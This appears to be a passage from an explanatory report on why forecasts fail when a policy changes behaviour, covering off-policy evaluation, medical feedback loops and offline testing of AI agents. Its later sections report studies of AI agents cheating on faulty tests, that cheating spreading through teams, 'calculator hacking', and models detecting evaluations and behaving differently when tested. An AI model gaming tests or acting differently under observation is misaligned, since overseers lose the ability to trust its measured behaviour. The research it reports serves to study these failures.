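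Chen (2018), in *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, tested five machine-learning methods on a similar task. Chen trained each method on families without a grant, then used it to forecast school attendance among families with one. Averaged over eight groups of children, the methods' errors ranged from 2.15 to 2.54 percentage points, compared with 2.76 for the structural model. Chen infers that the Lucas critique may not matter much in practice, at least for this kind of policy.

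The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Two of the five methods produced decision trees whose forecasts were the same with or without the grant, yet their average errors were lower than the structural model's. For children in the same year whose families had no grant, one of the two methods, CART, overestimated attendance in all eight groups, by 6.3 points on average. The grant raised attendance, so the same forecasts happened to be about right for families that received it.

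A model can therefore forecast attendance levels well even if it has learned nothing about the policy's effect. A better test would compare the forecast effect of the grant with its actual effect, which can be measured by comparison with the villages without grants. For girls aged 12 to 15 who were behind at school, attendance in 1998 was 70.7% with the grant and 57.3% without it. For boys in the same position, the figures were 72.2% and 70.0%. A forecaster who predicted these differences correctly would have shown some understanding of how families respond.

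The structural model did better in a longer simulation, which followed each family from marriage and also predicted its income, pregnancies and children's failures at school. The structural model's errors stayed below 10 points, while some machine-learning forecasts were off by almost 40. The longer simulation started with less information, and the structural model's assumptions about what families can choose partly made up for this.

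These methods are now old, and Chen left out neural networks because the data set was too small for them. The experiment also tested only part of Lucas's argument. Families had to respond to a payment they had never been offered, as in Marschak's case of an untried tax. But the payment followed a published scale, so they didn't need to infer the government's rule from its actions.

### Simulated customers

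An agent could also forecast the response to a new rule by describing the rule to a language model and asking it to answer as each of many different customers would. Gupta and Imas mention work by Benjamin Manning, Kehang Zhu and John Horton, in which a system built on language models proposes causal hypotheses and tests them in experiments on simulated people. One might argue that this method escapes Lucas's critique, because simulated people can reason about a rule that nobody has tried, whereas a regression can only extrapolate from past behaviour.

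The argument has some merit. If the pricing agent tells a simulated customer that the shop discounts every second week and that this is a full-price week, the customer will probably answer that it makes sense to wait, unless they need the item immediately. The agent could not have learned this from the shop's log.

But the agent also needs to know how many customers will wait for a discount. If w of the 100 regulars wait, alternating the discounts brings in a weekly average of $1,025 − $1.50 × w. That is $965 if 40 wait and $995 if 20 do. Alternating beats never discounting only if 16 or fewer wait. The agent can't get this number from the log, so the language model would have to estimate it from what it has learned about shoppers in general, who may be more or less patient than this shop's customers.

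The simulation also gives every customer the rule at the start, so its forecast, like Lucas's comparisons, leaves out the months when real customers are still learning it.

A set of simulated people is therefore best seen as a structural model whose assumptions nobody has written out. It may hold under a new policy, but the simulated people's ability to reason about the policy doesn't guarantee that it will. Checking it against famous past policy changes is difficult because the language model's training data may include how they turned out. More experiments on simulated people don't help, since they only reveal more about the language model. A better check for the shop would be to put up signs for a few randomly chosen discounts and compare how many real customers wait with the number the simulation predicts.

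### Agents that predict what a computer will do

For many AI agents, the environment is mostly software. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained language models to predict how seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, search engines, websites and Android phones, respond to an agent's actions. Given the history and the agent's next action, the model predicts the text the computer will return, such as an error message or the contents of the next screen. The training used more than 10 million recorded interactions.

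On the team's own benchmark, another language model grades each prediction against the real response on a scale from 0 to 100. The larger of the two Qwen-AgentWorld models averaged 58.7, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The Qwen model scored 68.5 on software engineering but only 37.8 on search, where a prediction has to match facts on the web that keep changing. Some of what the models learned carried over between environments. In one experiment, the last stage of training used only terminal data, yet scores for predicting search results rose from 20.2 to 32.0.

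The team also tested whether learning to predict makes a model better at acting. They trained a smaller model only to predict, one step at a time and without tools. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, rose from 33.3% before the training to 39.6% after it. In steps where the model wrote down what it expected to happen before acting, the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

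In one task, both versions of the model had to fix a mail server that was rejecting messages. The trained version correctly predicted that changing the routing alone would fail, because the server checks whether a recipient exists before it looks up the route. It changed the list of recipients instead. The untrained version had the order of the two steps wrong and ran out of time.

The Qwen Team regards the rise in accuracy as direct evidence that better prediction led to better action. The mail server example fits this explanation, but the comparison doesn't rule out others. Learning to predict a computer's output also gives a model practice in reasoning and in keeping track of long histories, which could improve its actions even if it doesn't use predictions to choose them. Giving a second model the same amount of training on another reasoning task would help separate these explanations.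 The accuracy figures also cover only steps where the model stated a prediction, so they could change if training affected when it states one.

A good enough world model can also stand in for the environment while an agent trains. The Qwen Team trained one search agent on a live search engine and another on a simulated one that returned invented facts. The team made the simulated engine leave details out of its summaries, so the agent had to open full pages to find them. On a test of collecting information from the real web, the agent trained in simulation scored 50.3% and the other 45.6%. The agent trained in simulation went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to about 4, while the one trained on live search dropped to about 1.5.

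This is Lucas's argument with AI agents in place of the public. The search engine's rule for writing summaries is the policy, and the agents' habits depend on it. If someone used records of agents trained on the live engine to forecast how many pages agents would open under the other rule, the forecast would be far too low.

Nothing in these tests adapts to the agent's habits in the same way. A terminal command does the same thing whether or not anyone expected the agent to type it, and a search engine in the tests doesn't change its results to suit what an agent usually looks for. The 78.3% therefore measures how well an agent predicts its effects on an environment whose rules stay fixed.

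## Evaluating an agent offline

Before letting an agent set any prices, a shop owner would like to know how much its pricing policy would earn. Off-policy evaluation is a way to estimate this using only the old manager's log. An agent whose actions change its environment can violate one of the assumptions this method relies on.

### Reweighting the log

The old policy chose some actions more often than the new one would, and others less often. The standard correction is to give each logged reward an importance weight. If β(a | s) is the probability that the old policy took action a in situation s, and π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy would take it, then

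- weight: w = π(a | s) / β(a | s)
- estimated value of the new policy: the average of w × reward

When a result depends on a series of actions, the weight is the product of the ratios for all of them.

The shop's manager set a discount with probability 0.1. To evaluate a policy of tossing a fair coin each week, an analyst gives each discount week a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each full-price week a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. A log of 100 weeks with 10 discounts then gives

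(10 × 5 × $1,050 + 90 × 5/9 × $1,000) / 100 = $1,025

This is what the shop would actually take.

The method needs coverage: the old policy must sometimes have taken each action that the new one would take in the same situation. If the manager had never set a discount, the log would have no data on what a discount earns, and the formula would divide by zero. The analyst must also know the probabilities in β. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) notes that the analyst can estimate missing probabilities from the log, though this introduces some bias.

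The log must also be free of hidden causes. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) gives a medical example in which the data must include all the information that clinicians used to choose treatments. The log from the shop whose manager discounted only during street festivals doesn't meet this condition, and reweighting it doesn't make the forecast for discounting every week any more accurate.

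Finally, the environment must stay fixed. The same action in the same situation must have the same results on average, whichever policy chose it.

### Alternating discounts again

Suppose the new policy offers a discount in even-numbered weeks and charges full price in odd-numbered weeks. In even weeks, a logged discount gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and a logged full price gets 0. In odd weeks, a logged full price gets 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and a logged discount gets 0. The weighted averages are $1,050 for even weeks and $1,000 for odd weeks, so the estimate is again $1,025. More data would bring the estimate closer to $1,025, but the shop would take $965 once customers knew the pattern.

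The log has good coverage, since both prices occur in both kinds of week, and it has no hidden causes. But it records only how customers behaved under the old rule, and reweighting the data cannot correct for this.

If customers learned only from the prices they had seen, they would start to wait after several weeks of alternating prices, even if the prices had alternated by chance. The log could then contain this response, and the analyst could look for it by treating each ten-week stretch as a unit and multiplying its ten ratios together. But the lottery produces a given ten-week alternating pattern with probability 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about once in 170,000 stretches, which would take more than 30,000 years to log.

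The estimate would still be right on average across many logs, but the estimate from any one log would be useless. A ten-year log contains 52 stretches. In 99.97% of such logs, no stretch matches the pattern, so every weight is zero and the estimate is $0 a week. In the rest, a single stretch has a weight of about 170,000 and the estimate is more than $3 million a week. The variance of the standard method's estimate grows exponentially with the number of decisions, as *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) points out.

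That paper builds on a remedy that weights each situation by how often it would arise under the new policy, instead of weighting whole histories. This helps if a short record captures everything that affects the outcome. For example, if customers look back only four weeks, the analyst can study full-price weeks that follow four weeks of alternating prices. Such weeks occur about once every 137 weeks, so a few decades of data would give a rough idea of how many customers wait.

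### A robot that wears itself out

Some environments change gradually in response to the agent's actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a robot that does one task a day. The robot earns 8 if it walks and 10 if it runs, but running wears out its motors and reduces all its later earnings by a fixed fraction.

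Let the loss be 5% for each day of running. Over 20 days, a robot that always runs earns

10 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁹) = 128

and one that always walks earns 160. Yet whatever condition the robot is in, running earns 25% more than walking that day. A short trial would also be misleading, because after ten days the running robot is still slightly ahead, with 80.3 against 80. The best plan is to walk for 15 days and run for the last five, when little time remains for the wear to matter, which earns 165.

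An analyst who noticed the robot's earnings falling might put this down to age or the weather. The analyst would then allow for a decline in future earnings but expect the same decline under every policy, and so would still recommend running. Chandak and colleagues designed a method, called OPEN, that separates the changes a policy causes from those that would happen anyway:

1. Divide the history into episodes, such as days, and use importance weights to estimate what the new policy would have earned in each one.
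2. Replace each estimate with a prediction based on the estimate before it. This removes much of the random error, which would otherwise make the link between one episode and the next look weaker than it is.
3. Fit a relation between earnings in one episode and earnings in the next, and give more weight to pairs in which the robot's actions in the earlier episode were likely under the new policy.
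4. Apply the relation repeatedly to forecast future earnings.

The extra weights in step 3 are the main innovation. Suppose that the robot chose between walking and running by tossing a coin while producing the log, and that its condition and the amount it could have earned by walking both fell by about 2.5% a day as a result. Extending that trend would wrongly forecast the same decline for a robot that always walks. Walking causes no wear, so that robot's income would be steady. The extra weights give the correct forecast because they ignore days that followed a run and double the weight of days that followed a walk.

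Chandak and colleagues allow the environment to change, but they still assume policy-invariance in how it changes. Given a policy's current performance and which policy is in use, they assume the probabilities for its next performance are the same throughout the history and the future. They also allow a version that takes several recent performances into account. The assumption fails for a motor that wears down without any visible effect until it breaks, because past performance can't be used to predict the failure.

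OPEN was tested on the robot and three other simulations: a car whose engine weakens more the harder the agent drives it, a patient with diabetes whose body changes for outside reasons, and a fleet of air ambulances affected by both wear and outside events. A standard method that ignored change did well when nothing changed, but its errors grew as the environment changed faster. A method that assumed the changes had outside causes did better, and OPEN generally did best. In one run, the log came from a robot that mostly walked, and OPEN correctly predicted that the robot's reward would fall faster if it ran more often.

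OPEN's estimates could still vary widely when change was fast. OPEN gives a single figure with no margin of error, and Chandak and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to use it unmodified where safety is at stake. The method requires change to follow a rule, and the researchers wrote one into every simulation.

The method would not fix the shop's forecast. An episode would have to be long enough for customers to notice a pattern, and the manager's lottery almost never produces one that long. If the shop told customers about the new rule, their behaviour would change at once, and there would be no earlier trend for the method to extend.

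### Medical predictions that stay accurate and cause harm

Many organisations skip off-policy evaluation and instead check whether a model predicts well, first on old records and then in use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how a medical model can pass both checks and still harm patients.

In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to cancer patients near the end of life. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. A model based on tumour growth rate predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

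Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of these survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with treatment and 20% without.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival before the model | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Six-month survival with the model in use | 60% | 20% | 40% |

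The AUC, a common measure of a model's accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Although one patient in ten has died for lack of treatment, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. The old policy treated either everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups, and the new policy treats only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a cutoff. If treatment doesn't make the outcome less likely in either group, the AUC can't fall under the new policy. If the outcome is good, such as survival, and the old policy treated everyone, the new policy also harms any group that benefited from treatment and no longer gets it. Both results hold regardless of how accurate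 the model was on the old records.

The same rise in AUC can therefore be good or bad news:

| Patients treated under the new policy | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the best outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with the best outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those with the worst outlook | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
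| Those with the worst outlook | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

If doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, those patients have fewer heart attacks and the model appears to get worse. A hospital that judged the model only by its AUC might withdraw it even though it was helping doctors save lives.

In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would at least reveal that something had changed, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But a model that improves patients' outcomes also loses its calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in this setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, then it either left each group's treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Retraining would hide the harm again. The new model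 would correctly predict 20% survival and the hospital would go on withholding treatment, so the model would be performatively stable.

The hospital couldn't have discovered the danger through off-policy evaluation, since its records contained no untreated patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors withhold ECMO from stem-cell transplant patients because a model predicts a less than 10% chance of survival, fewer of them may survive. Doctors may also fail to notice when the technology improves enough to help such patients.

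### What tests of language-model agents hold constant

A language-model agent may take dozens of steps on a task, and each step affects what it sees next. Testing it live is expensive, so researchers often test it on records instead. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests such as Mind2Web, which show an agent saved copies of web pages and compare its choices with those of a person who did the same task. *TraceDance* (2026) builds tests from records of agents in use, and grades only the agent's next turn at a chosen point. These tests can find particular mistakes, but the website or user never responds to what the agent does.

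In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how quickly such records stop applying. Some systems save money by switching between a small and a large model during a task, and developers often evaluate the switching rule by combining records of each model working alone. Gonuguntla let an agent work on real software bugs, stopped it partway, rebuilt the exact state of the computer, and continued with the other model. As a control, the same model also continued from the same point. The table gives the share of the remaining logged steps that came before the agent first did something different, and so still applied.

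| Continuation | From an early point | From a late point |
|---|---|---|
| Small model replaced by large | 3% | 34% |
| Small model continues | 27% | 63% |
| Large model replaced by small | 8% | 39% |
| Large model continues | 74% | 86% |

Even without a switch, the records only partly applied, because the software running the models sometimes gave different outputs for the same input. But switching made a large difference. A method that combined the records predicted none of the three successes that followed a switch, and predicted two that didn't happen. These small models hardly ever fixed a bug, so there were too few cases to measure how often the method fails.

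Importance weights are little help here because, over 50 steps, the product of the ratios becomes either tiny or enormous. Each action is also a piece of text, and the old model may have been very unlikely to write what the new one would, so the log lacks coverage of the new model's actions.

Records can work better when the new model is similar to the old one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They used these replies to estimate how often the new model would misbehave in various ways, then compared the estimates with its behaviour after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

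The estimates of the rates themselves were less reliable. In 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, they were closer to the actual rate than an assumption of no change would have been. The worst error was for a form of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and occurred at a rate of 35.2.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools worked. They also had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own users and from users of the earlier GPT-5.2. The rates from the two sets never differed by more than a factor of about 2.5, so users' side of the conversation changed only modestly between the two models. The result can't be extended to a model that people would use very differently, and the method doesn't show how users would react to the new replies.

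Simulated users react to what an agent does, but they can make it look more successful than it is with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people playing the same roles, using the same agent on 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the models gave too much information at the start and were too polite. 49% of GPT-4o's turns were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

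An agent's measured success rate also depends on the simulator. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same and found success rates from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time when Americans played the customer. Some of that gap comes from selecting tasks with a simulated success rate of zero, which can't be an overestimate. But on tasks with 60% success in simulation, the agent succeeded only 39% of the time with people. The simulations also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American English than for speakers of standard American English.

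Better simulated conversations would still leave out what customers learn between conversations. If an agent gives refunds to anyone who complains twice, people will find out and start complaining twice. A simulated customer won't learn to do this if it starts each conversation with no memory of the last one or of what friends have said. The test therefore holds the public's beliefs about the agent's policy fixed, as the manager's log does in the shop.

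### Agents that behave differently in groups

Other agents may read an agent's work and act on it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Among agents based on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

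Being in a team did not by itself explain the cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated, but Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions about how the system accepted code. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team members cheated without it. The 7% rate was therefore accurate for the instructions and information in that test, but a poor forecast for any others.

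A low individual rate of cheating can also matter in a group because cheating can spread. If 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will, and if an automatic check accepts the cheat, the other agents have an example to follow. Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But no agent cheated on the second problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the team experiments, so the spread depends on both the task and the model.

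Groups can also fail without breaking any rules. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several people with teams in which each person had their own agent. In a task where researchers shared a limited computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single coordinator achieved 64%. In larger teams, many agents never acted. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams initially did worse than a coordinator, but clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised their success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator didn't receive those instructions, so this doesn't show that teams are better, but it does show that the teams' failures weren't due to a lack of ability.

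Testing agents one at a time can miss such effects even when it measures each agent's behaviour perfectly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. With two of the models, agents chose each service about as often when everyone in a group received the same random number as when they received different ones. But groups did much better with different numbers, because their members were less likely to crowd into the same service.

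A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models from each company did better than older ones. The evidence on whether models act on this ability is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions, and another in which it had little effect on open-weight models. If a model does behave better when it detects a test, its score is a reduced-form regularity, like the Phillips curve. It describes behaviour under the tester's policy and may fail under the policy of deployment. Repeating the test would make the score more precise without showing whether it carries over to deployment.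 Tests that resemble real use can reduce the problem. In Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations, models concluded they were being tested about as often as they did in real traffic.

### What live evidence adds

Finding out how people or other agents respond to a new policy usually requires putting it into effect somewhere. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which a random selection of doctors can use the model and the rest can't. The difference in survival between the two groups' patients measures the effect of using the model, regardless of how accurate its predictions look. Comparing survival before and after deployment is weaker evidence, because other treatments and policies may have changed at the same time.

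A chain of shops could likewise alternate discounts at randomly chosen branches. It has to randomise whole branches because customers respond to a branch's rule, which they could not learn if it changed from week to week. The trial also has to last long enough for them to learn it. Suppose the branches are otherwise alike, and other causes make each branch's weekly takings vary with a standard deviation of $100. The chain would need about 128 weeks of data under each rule, or 13 weeks from each of ten branches, to have an 80% chance of detecting the $35 difference between alternating and never discounting. All of that data would have to come from after customers had learned the rule.

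Even a good trial may not show what would happen if every branch adopted the change permanently. Patient customers might visit a nearby branch that has a discount that week, which they couldn't do if every branch followed the same schedule. Competitors might ignore a trial in ten branches but respond to a change in all of them. Customers who know that the trial is temporary may also stock up, as Lucas's firms did when they expected a tax credit to disappear.

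Staged release means giving a new system to a small share of users, then gradually to more. It limits the damage from a bad policy and provides data on real responses, but effects that depend on scale may not appear until late. Suppose a traffic service has 10,000 users who all follow its advice, and a road has room for another 1,000 cars. If the service recommends the road to 1% of its users and then to 5%, the road stays clear, as forecast. When it recommends the road to everyone, ten times as many cars arrive as the road has room for. Cheating that spreads between agents could also be hard to see at first if the few agents in an early stage seldom read one another's work.

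If the first users in a staged release are volunteers, their response may not be typical. Choosing users at random solves this problem and makes each stage a small trial, though it still can't show what happens at a larger scale.

Announcing a policy saves the time people would need to discover it, as with the shop's randomly placed signs. If the chain announces alternating discounts at randomly chosen branches and customers believe it, takings there should average $965 from the first two weeks onward. Suppose they average $995 instead, which means that 20 customers per branch are waiting. If only 20 are patient, takings will stay at $995. If 40 are patient but half don't yet believe the announcement, takings will fall to $965 once they do. The chain can't tell from the first two weeks of data which is true.
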